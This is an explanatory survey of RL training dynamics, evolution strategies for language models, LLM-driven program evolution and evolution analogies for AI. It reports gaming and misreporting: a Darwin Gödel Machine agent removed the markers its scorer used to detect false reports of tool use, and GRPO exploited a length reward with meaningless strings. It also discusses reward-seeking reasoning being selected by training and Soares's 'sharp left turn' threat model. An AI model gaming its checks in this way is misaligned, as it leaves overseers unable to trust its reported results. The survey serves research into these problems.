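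Whether RL follows the replicator equation depends on how it turns rewards into parameter changes. Suppose a model has one adjustable number *θ<sub>i</sub>* for each strategy and picks strategy *i* with a probability proportional to e<sup>*θ<sub>i</sub>*</sup>. Ordinary policy gradient moves each *θ<sub>i</sub>* in proportion to the slope of average reward, which is *p<sub>i</sub>*(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r̄*). Natural policy gradient rescales the step according to how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters. This removes the factor *p<sub>i</sub>*, so *θ<sub>i</sub>* moves at the rate *r<sub>i</sub>* − *r̄*. Because the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the *θ*s, they then follow the replicator equation exactly. Soubki and colleagues credit Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) with connecting natural policy gradient to the replicator equation.

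Under ordinary policy gradient, a rare strategy spreads slowly both because it has little probability to multiply and because the model seldom samples it. If a good strategy has a single rival, its probability rises only from 0.01 to 0.011 in 10 time units. A higher learning rate could make up for some of this, but ordinary policy gradient also spends a larger share of its time at low probabilities. Of the time it takes to go from 0.01 to 0.5, it spends 88 percent reaching 0.1, compared with 52 percent for natural policy gradient.

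Soubki and colleagues' experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which slightly offsets the handicap. GRPO takes the difference between each answer's reward and the group average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards, a single success among eight answers gets a weight of 2.6, while four successes get a weight of 1 each.

Neither result carries over exactly to a large network, where different answers share parameters and an update that favours one also changes the probabilities of others. Both equations also describe averages. In practice, a strategy with probability 0.01 has only an 8 percent chance of appearing among eight answers to a question. A probability of one in a billion is above zero, but a strategy that rare would almost certainly not appear in a million trials.

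### Behaviours that pay in many tasks

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies the same reasoning to an AI system's motivations in what it calls the behavioural selection model. In this model, a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that the behaviour it leads to gets the pattern selected, and its final likelihood also depends on its initial likelihood. These two factors correspond to the growth rate and the starting share in the replicator equation.

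In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research aim to replace such informal arguments with measurements. Their Trait Selection Decomposition formally describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and they checked this account across several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will earn reward and doing that.

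Training on varied tasks might favour general habits because they can earn reward in more trials. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 trials, 100 in each of ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn reward in 100 trials, while a habit that helps with all ten can earn it in 1,000. If all the trials were of a kind that both habits help with, both could earn reward in all 1,000, and whichever was more common at the start would probably keep its lead. This reasoning depends on the general habit being a single thing inside the network, so that strengthening it in one task strengthens it in the others.

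*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training, as long as the training is diverse enough. For it to dominate, each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor. This result applies to the toy model and doesn't establish how rare reward-seeking is in real models before RL.

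### Why training can lose good strategies

When several types are equally good, genetic drift eventually removes all but one. Ordinary policy gradient also narrows the choice, even without chance. Suppose two strategies always give the right answer, and a model uses them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Under the replicator equation, both grow at the same rate, so the first stays twice as common until they reach two thirds and one third. Under ordinary policy gradient, *θ* rises faster for the first because the model samples it more often, so its lead widens.

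*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" of this sort. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified setting in which training eventually keeps only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. With even a very small penalty for departing from the original model, the strategies that survive instead keep their original proportions, as they do under the replicator equation.

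Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that the loss of strategies can eventually ruin a model. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five variants of RL. In each case, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly.

Huang and colleagues define a strategy by how training affects answers rather than by what the answers look like. For each answer, they calculate which direction of change in the parameters would make it more probable. If the directions for two answers are similar, rewarding one also makes the other more likely. A strategy is a group of answers that raise each other's probability in this way and respond similarly to updates from other answers. To test whether these groups match distinctions a human reader would recognise, they had an AI model sort correct solutions to mathematics problems by method. Solutions that used the same method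 reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different ones.

Their explanation of the collapse combines two theorems. The first is that, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100 percent, RL soon puts nearly all of the probability for a question on one strategy. The second is that a model needs some minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate over a varied set of questions. Training therefore reduces the number of strategies until the model has too few, and accuracy falls.

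The evidence is stronger for the first half of this explanation. To check the second theorem, the researchers asked an AI model to list solution methods for 1,000 mathematics problems and used the lowest count, four, as their estimate of how many strategies a problem allows. Models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters all had at least as many strategies as the theorem requires. But a model could meet that minimum even if a shortage of strategies had nothing to do with collapse.

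A better test is to preserve the strategies and see whether accuracy remains stable. Huang and colleagues' method, Mesh Learning, gives the model several suggested approaches to each training question, which another AI model wrote in advance. It also adds a term to the training objective that stops any one approach from growing much faster than the rest. With this method, accuracy stayed stable and finished as much as 13.4 percentage points above strong alternatives for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. This supports the explanation, though the suggested approaches may also have helped by giving the models information that the other methods lacked.

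Penalties for departing from the original model did not prevent the collapse in these experiments. Huang and colleagues prove that such a penalty fails if the best strategy's reward is far enough above the second best's. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, which concerns equally valid strategies.

### Does RL create behaviour or only select it?

If RL only redistributes probability among answers a model could already give, the base model, meaning the model before RL, limits what RL can achieve. Researchers often test this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@N for a large *N* is meant to show how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

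RL can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@1024. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5 percent of the time. Its Pass@1 is 5 percent, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it solves nearly all of them. If RL raises its success rate to 90 percent on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, Pass@1 rises to 54 percent and Pass@1024 falls to 60 percent.

Cheng and colleagues describe the disagreement over which of these effects is typical. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL could raise a model's Pass@1 but lower its Pass@N, which suggests that RL makes models more reliable at what they could already do. Liu and colleagues (2025), however, reported that prolonged RL increased the range of problems a model could solve.

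Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 200 updates, with 16 answers to each of 512 problems per update, or about 1.6 million trials. Most often, and especially in mathematics, RL raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on a task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, RL raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its Pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 coding exercises to the mathematics training data reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's Pass@1024 on one set of programming problems.

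So both earlier findings can be right, but a rise in Pass@1024 does not show whether RL creates anything new. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of solving it in 1,024. If RL raises the success rate to one in 100, the model will almost certainly solve it, even if it uses a method it already had. Pass@N can also overstate the base model's ability. When the answer is a small whole number, some of the 1,024 attempts may reach it by luck, despite faulty reasoning.

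Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the solutions themselves. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks, sampled 16 answers to each from Qwen before RL and 16 after, and used a language model to identify each answer's main strategy, or "route". The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, the base model's 16 answers used three routes, while all 16 answers after RL used one of them, a binary search. This narrowing is milder than the near-total concentration in Huang and colleagues' first theorem, though the two teams define strategies differently.

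After RL, 487 of the 3,840 answers (12.7 percent) also followed a route absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For example, one question asked for places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 base answers compared the occurrences pair by pair, but 11 of the 16 answers after RL ran a binary search over lists of occurrences.

Sixteen answers are too few to prove that such a route is new. A route that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers, and one that it uses 1 percent of the time has an 85 percent chance. Even in the binary-search example, the base model could have used that route up to 17 percent of the time, at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a frequency of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 answers without one case.

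Even with no training in between, a second batch of 16 answers from the base model would include some routes missing from the first. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to gauge how much a sample has missed, puts the share of answers using new routes at the number of routes seen exactly once divided by the number of answers. If one route per question appeared only once, that share would be about 6 percent. The 12.7 percent is evidence of novelty only to the extent that it exceeds this background rate. Labelling mistakes by the language model could also inflate the figure.

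A language model gives practically every possible behaviour some chance of occurring, and no number of samples can show that a probability is exactly zero. It is more useful to ask whether RL can make common a behaviour that the base model would not produce in any realistic number of attempts. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will get all ten right about once in 10 billion attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model will complete the full solution about 35 percent of the time. RL would then have put the full solution within reach by improving steps the base model could already sometimes do. This is cumulative selection, and it works only if the intermediate stages are also rewarded.

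In Cheng and colleagues' theoretical model, a strategy can spread to problems where it has never earned reward. When training multiplies a strategy's probability relative to its rivals on one question, it also multiplies it on similar questions, by the same factor raised to the power of the questions' similarity. A strategy that becomes 100 times as probable relative to its rivals on easy questions would therefore become 10 times as probable on a hard question with a similarity of 0.5. If the strategies that training favours are all wrong for some other task, the trained model loses the right ones, which Cheng and colleagues propose as an explanation for why their models got worse at some tasks outside mathematics. They also use the theoretical model to derive how performance grows with the amount of computation.

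In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid the sampling problem by using an artificial task in which a model rewrites strings of symbols according to a grammar. Because they know exactly what the pretraining data contained, they don't have to infer the model's earlier skills from a handful of answers. They conclude that RL combines simple skills into higher-level strategies. It is less clear how often this happens in large language models, because their pretraining text covers so much that we can rarely be certain a strategy was missing from it.

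After RL, the text in which models reason before they answer sometimes contains odd or apparently meaningless language, which is another sign that RL can go beyond the base model. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that this drift arises specifically when a model learns a new reasoning task, where the target behaviour cannot be drawn out of the base model. Koller also proves that training on worked examples limits the drift, while RL with automatically checked answers puts no bound on it. When the reward depends only on the final answer, wording that leads to the same result can drift as a neutral trait does in a population. Koller further proves that any constraint on the drift also constrains the model's expected reward.

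## How well does it work to evolve AI systems and programs directly?

Evolutionary methods can train language models with billions of parameters, and they have found new algorithms and mathematical constructions. Fine-tuning a model by evolving its parameters works about as well as RL on the task being trained, but it changes more of the model. When researchers evolve programs, the results often depend more on the language model that proposes changes than on the evolutionary search. Repeatedly sampling from the same model has matched several elaborate evolutionary systems at equal cost.

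### Evolving a language model's parameters

Earlier work on evolution strategies used networks with at most a few million parameters and often 10,000 or more noisy copies per iteration. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 copies per iteration.

In each iteration, all the noisy copies answer the same questions. A copy always picks its most probable next token, so two copies' scores can differ only because of their noise. The algorithm then updates the model:

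*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ* + (*α*/*N*) Σ *Z<sub>i</sub>ε<sub>i</sub>*

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *α* for the step size, *N* for the number of copies and *ε<sub>i</sub>* for the noise in copy *i*. *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the copy's score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, as in GRPO, so copies that score below average push the model away from their noise. The computer can regenerate the noise from a random seed instead of storing billions of values.

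Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a model can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. When all three methods used the same number of evaluated answers, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points over seven models, compared with 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, an older RL method. The smallest model rose from 0.1 to 14.4 percent under ES but never passed 0.5 percent under RL.

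Other teams found a much smaller difference. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO on four tasks with two models. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by less than five points. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found that ES scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher on all four of its tasks after 300 iterations. The table shows accuracy on Countdown, in percent.

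| Model | Team | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues | 74.5 | 78.6 |

The two teams' ES results for Llama are close, but their GRPO results differ by 23 points. The large advantage over RL that Qiu and colleagues found for ES is therefore probably due in large part to how they ran GRPO, even though they searched for good GRPO settings for each model.

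### Why thirty copies can be enough

Thirty guesses are too few to find the gradient in billions of dimensions. With 7 billion parameters, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.00007, so the model moves roughly 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from a similar argument that evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable when they search all of a language model's parameters.

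Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain why it can work anyway. Sideways movement does harm only where the score curves downwards. In their model, the expected gain from one step is approximately

*α*|*g*|²/*s* − *α*² tr(*Q*)/(2*N*)

where *g* is the gradient, *s* is the standard deviation of the copies' scores divided by the size of the noise, and tr(*Q*) is the downward curvature added up over all directions. More copies shrink only the second term, so once that term is small, further copies add almost nothing. When Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 copies.

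If the score depends on only 1,000 of the 7 billion directions, a step based on 30 copies still moves the model about 15,000*α* sideways, but only about 6*α* of this is in directions that affect the score. The step moves the model at most about *α* along the gradient. The gain from moving along the gradient is proportional to the step size, while the harm from moving sideways grows with the square of the step size, so a small enough step improves the score.

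The same reasoning explains how a model can improve even when every noisy copy is worse than the original, as happened during much of the training in Dailey and colleagues' experiments. With their settings, the noise in a copy was about 11 times as large as the resulting update. The damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance from the original, so it was about 120 times as large for a copy as for the updated model. But all the copies were almost equally far from the original, so this damage lowered their scores by similar amounts, and the differences between the scores still showed which directions were better. An asexual population could not improve this way, because if all offspring are less fit than their parents, the next generation is less fit too.

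Dailey and colleagues also tried moving only towards the best of the 30 copies, with a step as long as the usual update. The model improved, but less than with averaging. This is evidence against Kucharavy and colleagues' argument that averaging guesses is a mistake.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how many copies ES needs. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models three and six times as large did about equally well with 16, 32 or 64. The number needed also depends on the type of reward. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single pair of opposite perturbations can be enough if the reward is graded, but right-or-wrong rewards often seem to require about 30. Copies often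 tie under such rewards, and a tie gives no information about which way to move.

### Drift and forgetting

A direction that doesn't affect the training task may still affect the model's other abilities. Hoy and colleagues showed that ES makes a random walk in such directions, so after *T* iterations a model with *d* parameters has moved a distance of about *α*√(*dT*/*N*). For their model, with *d* = 4 billion parameters, *N* = 30 copies and *α* = 0.00075, the formula gives 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 and 1.8. The random walk resembles genetic drift, which is also stronger in small populations.

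Training on four tasks in a row lowered the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 percent and raised the GRPO model's to 78.3. But on a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

Drift continues even when the model has stopped learning. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 iterations of ES, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling until it was about 10 percent below its best. Under GRPO it stayed level. Stopping early therefore helps. Hoy and colleagues' models stayed fairly stable on earlier tasks with 100 iterations per task, but not with 300. Their formula also implies that using 3,000 copies instead of 30 would reduce the distance the model drifts tenfold, but would require 100 times as many trials.

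Qiu and colleagues had found that when they rewarded a model for short answers, ES changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did for a similar reward. GRPO sometimes exploited the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, which ES never did. Hoy and colleagues suggest that their own results differ from these because the tasks or models were different.

### Larger populations at lower cost

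Larger populations would be more practical if each noisy copy took less computation to run. Most of a network's parameters are in matrices, and ordinary ES needs a separate noise value for every entry. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is 16.8 million values per copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that multiplies a random column by a random row, so 8,192 values produce noise for the whole matrix. All the copies share the main calculation, and each adds a small correction. With large populations, this made training about 100 times as fast for models with a billion parameters.

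Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, for a matrix of this size, restricting the noise this way raises the variance of the estimated gradient by only 0.098 percent. The restriction hardly matters because random guessing in 16.8 million dimensions is already so imprecise. EGGROLL also evaluates each noise matrix twice, once added and once subtracted, while their version evaluates it once and compares the score with the average of the other copies. With the same training time, their version was significantly more accurate than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly less accurate in none. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gain was about 8 points on each of two sets of mathematics problems.

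Sarkar and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35 percent on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23 percent with GRPO, using the same hardware and the same amount of time. They used a type of network that needs little memory per answer, which suits EGGROLL. With EGGROLL, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 7 to 33 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after 12 hours on 32 chips. They could not run GRPO at that size because it needed too much memory.

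Sarkar and colleagues also used evolution strategies to pretrain a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 copies per iteration. With the largest population, the model's error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar size trained by plain gradient descent on batches of the same size. However, evolution strategies took about 180 times as much computing time. Populations of two did far worse. Small populations seem to work for fine-tuning because pretraining has already brought the model to a point where many changes to its weights are harmless and some are useful.

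ES needs only one score for each copy, so it can train for properties that show up only across separate conversations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked each copy trivia questions and, in a separate context, whether it knew the answers. They rewarded correct answers and accurate self-reports. One 3-billion-parameter model's ability to tell what it knew rose from 0.29 to 1.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 2.5 is nearly perfect.

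### Evolving the settings of training

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, applies selection to training settings, such as the learning rate. It trains many networks in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own settings. From time to time, a network in the bottom fifth by performance copies the parameters and settings of one in the top fifth. It then changes the settings slightly, for instance by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training.

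An ordinary search for good settings trains each network to the end and discards all but one. Population-based training moves computation to promising networks while they are still learning, and it can adjust settings whose best values change during a run. But it favours settings that bring quick gains. For example, lowering the learning rate often improves the score at once but slows later progress, so selection can lower it too soon.

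The method suits networks small enough to train many times, such as those that control simulated robots. Pretraining one full-size language model already takes an enormous amount of compute, and training a population of them would multiply that. Researchers have used evolution on language models with less compute by merging existing models. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, for example, evolved recipes for combining the parameters and layers of several models, which requires testing each mixture but no further gradient descent.

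### Evolving programs

In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch combined evolutionary search with a language model. The model wrote new versions of a single function, a computer scored them, and the best ones went into later prompts as examples. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions per dimension so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions it found 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. But according to *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), FunSearch needed a very large amount of computation to find a good program.

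*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that can change whole programs. One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii.

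*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve evolves programs. The system puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to the code. The system then runs the new program and passes its output to an evaluator. Only correct programs with high scores enter the database, where they can become parents of later programs.

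If AlphaEvolve kept only the best program, it could get stuck on a design with no room for improvement. One remedy is to divide the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. Another, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best one of each kind, so a short program does not have to outscore a long one to be kept.

On the circle problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from about 2.634 to 2.63586. Its best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Larger matrices can be split into blocks and multiplied by using the new method repeatedly, which compounds the saving.

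Google DeepMind (2025) also used AlphaEvolve in its data centres, in chip design and in AI training. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. A faster way to divide up matrix multiplications cut the training time of Gemini, the language model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1 percent.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and organises its work. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its failed tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the resulting agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The language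 model's parameters don't change.

The first agent solved 20 percent of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent. In separate tests, Zhang and colleagues found that progress was slower when a fixed agent made all the modifications and when each new agent had to descend from the latest one instead of any in the archive. The archive helped because some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents.

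An agent's own score may therefore be a poor measure of its value as a parent. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor that Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced later in 2025, scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. This is closer to biological fitness, which also depends on descendants.

### How much does the evolutionary search add?

Measuring what the search itself contributes requires comparing it with a simpler method that uses the same language model and budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) uses two such baselines. Random sampling generates many independent programs with the model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, and then generates another batch. It builds on earlier programs but does not favour the high-scoring ones.

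One study compared two baselines, random sampling and sequential sampling, with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. With $20 per problem, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. With 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat it on eight of ten tasks of designing rules of thumb for hard optimisation problems. ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem, so chance may have decided some of those comparisons.

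Whether evolution helps should depend on how far the model can get in one attempt. Suppose a solution requires three improvements, and each appears in one of every 20 proposals. All three would appear together once in 8,000 attempts, but a search that keeps each improvement it finds needs about 60. But if the model can write the complete solution once in ten attempts, repeated sampling is enough and evolution adds little.

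Some of Gideoni and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. In ten machine-learning competitions, random sampling matched or beat a specialised system called AIDE in only two, while sequential sampling did so in six, so building on earlier work helped even without selection for high scores. It made no difference in the "kissing" problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, even though a model's first attempts often don't extend known constructions and so leave room for improvement. In 11 dimensions, random and sequential sampling both reached 438 spheres, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, but it probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge in its instructions, so its result can't be credited to evolutionary search alone.

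Other studies found more benefit from evolution. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024) compared four methods on four problems with nine language models, and concluded that evolutionary search was important. In *CoEvoP&R* (2026), which evolves rules for placing components on a chip, one-shot sampling reduced wiring congestion by 13.4 percent, while evolution guided only by scores reduced it by 26.4 percent. Both used 24 of the most compute-intensive evaluations, but evolution took 29 hours of processor time instead of 16, so the comparison wasn't quite equal.

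Researchers have also removed parts of evolutionary systems to see which ones matter. In *SimpleEvol* (2026), performance fell most when the system no longer kept its best program so far. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), the most useful part was written advice that the system generates when progress stalls. But *The Little Scientist* (2026) found that the best programs from every search design it tested scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on its benchmark. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems with matched budgets. This shows that some designs can perform better than others, but the comparison didn't include simple sampling, so it doesn't show that evolution was necessary.

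How people set up the problem can matter more than any of these choices. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in only one of three without it.

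### Proposals from a trained model

Unlike mutations in DNA, a language model's changes to a program are guided by what it has learned. Suppose an improvement requires 20 particular characters, each from an alphabet of 100. Random typing would produce them on average once in 10<sup>40</sup> attempts. A language model trained on vast amounts of human code may write them on its first try, and it can use information about why the previous version failed.

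*ReForge* (2026) compares random changes with changes proposed by a language model, using software that chooses the quality of streaming video. The software had to adapt to new types of network in several stages. Evolutionary search without a language model was slightly ahead after the first stage, scoring 1.770 against 1.756, but in the third and fourth stages it found no change large enough to pass the acceptance test. The language model found an acceptable change in the fourth stage in every repetition, although its final lead was small. In *CoEvoP&R*, random changes to the rules also lost most of the gains.

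These systems therefore start with a great deal that natural selection had to find by trial and error. They are fast partly because their training data included the work of human programmers and mathematicians, so the number of cycles they need doesn't show how many a blind search would need. More knowledge can help further. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), evolution based only on the model's own knowledge raised the score of a program that predicts the properties of molecules from 0.791 to 0.797. When the system could also search the scientific literature, the score reached 0.815.

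A model's proposals may also cluster around familiar ideas, so the most capable model isn't always the best choice. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that stronger models usually made better suggestions and needed fewer steps. But on one fairly simple problem, running the cheapest model many times was the cheapest way to beat the best published result, and it cost a few dollars. The model's less informed suggestions may have added useful variety.

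### The need for an automatic scorer

Evolving programs requires scoring hundreds or thousands of candidates, far more than people could judge by hand. Automatic scoring is easy for circle packing, where a computer can check every overlap. It is much harder for a scientific theory or an essay, whose quality no short program can measure. Scoring can be difficult even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the goals and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

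When scores are noisy, selection can pick the luckiest candidate instead of the best. If 50 designs are equally good and each accuracy measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest score will on average be about 4.5 points too high. Gideoni and colleagues saw this problem when they searched for ways to organise several calls to a language model on competition mathematics. The winning designs scored more than 10 points lower on a new set of problems than on the problems used for selection. Taking the most common of several answers lost only about 5 points, and it did better on the new set than any of the designs. When the researchers retested the most promising designs more thoroughly before choosing one, random sampling found a design about as good as a majority vote among ten answers.

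Selection also rewards any way of raising the score, including ones that defeat the score's purpose. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scorer used to detect these false reports.

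## Does training correspond to evolution or to learning within a lifetime?

Training resembles evolution in some ways and learning within a lifetime in others, but neither likeness is close enough to support a forecast alone. The comparison matters because brains learn far faster than species evolve. If training corresponds to evolution, a trained model might begin to learn much faster than it did during training, and its abilities might jump as human abilities did. If training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, the faster kind of learning is already under way, so that particular jump does not lie ahead.

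### Two ways to match them

Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution and points out that both need a lot of experience. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person with a similar command of language ever sees. Once trained, however, a model can learn a new skill from a few examples in its prompt, much as people can learn one from an explanation or a few examples. In this comparison, the model's parameters correspond to the genome, and one session with the model corresponds to a lifetime.

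Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, instead matches the genome with the code that engineers write to train a model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) In his analogy, training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and the trained model to the adult. Evolution corresponds to the engineers' work, or at most to an automated search over a few settings, such as population-based training.

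| In biology | Buckman's mapping | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent | Engineers revising the training code |
| Genome | Trained parameters | Training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | Learning from the prompt | Training |
| Where a sudden gain could come from | A model that learns quickly in use | A better learning algorithm |

The mathematical links between gradient descent and selection don't settle the matter, because they concern single steps and not what survives from one lifetime to the next. Comparing how much information genomes, brains and models store is more helpful. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, only a fraction of which could encode knowledge, while the outer layer of the brain has more than 100 trillion connections. Byrnes concedes that counting connections overstates how much a brain stores, but the gap is so large that almost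 everything an adult knows must come from learning. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, much of it knowledge of the world. In this respect, trained parameters are more like an adult's brain than a genome. Buckman accepts that this counts against his mapping, as does the fact that a model knows far more at the start of a session than a baby does at birth.

Byrnes also argues that engineers are unlikely to leave the design of a learning algorithm to an automated search. Such searches work best for programs that are complicated but need little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. If testing one candidate takes a month and shows only whether it beats the last one, a year of tests in sequence yields at most 12 bits, enough to choose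 among 4,096 designs.

Byrnes allows one case in which the evolution analogy could hold, where training produces a model that already has a great deal of knowledge and can keep adding to it indefinitely without further changes to its parameters. In 2021 he thought this unlikely, because the ability to learn what is in a textbook adds little to a model that already has that knowledge, so training would reward the knowledge more than the ability to learn. But he granted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already fitted part of the description.

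### The argument for a sudden jump

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), bases a forecast on human evolution. Natural selection acted on apes continuously and without foresight, and eventually produced a species whose abilities rose abruptly by evolutionary standards. With machines, humans fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry far more cargo. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because the general abilities they had evolved for other purposes were enough.

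Soares expects the same of AI. He thinks training will at some point produce a system whose skills extend to fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that whatever training had kept the system safe would stop working at that point. The argument doesn't require AI systems to improve themselves, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

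A common version of the argument adds a mechanism based on how evolution, which changes a species once per generation, produced brains that learn from one second to the next. If gradient descent likewise produces a fast learner inside a model, that learner could soon gain abilities faster than gradient descent can add them. This version depends on Buckman's mapping, or something close to it. It also doesn't explain the timing, because mice and crows learn within their lifetimes too but haven't developed advanced technology.

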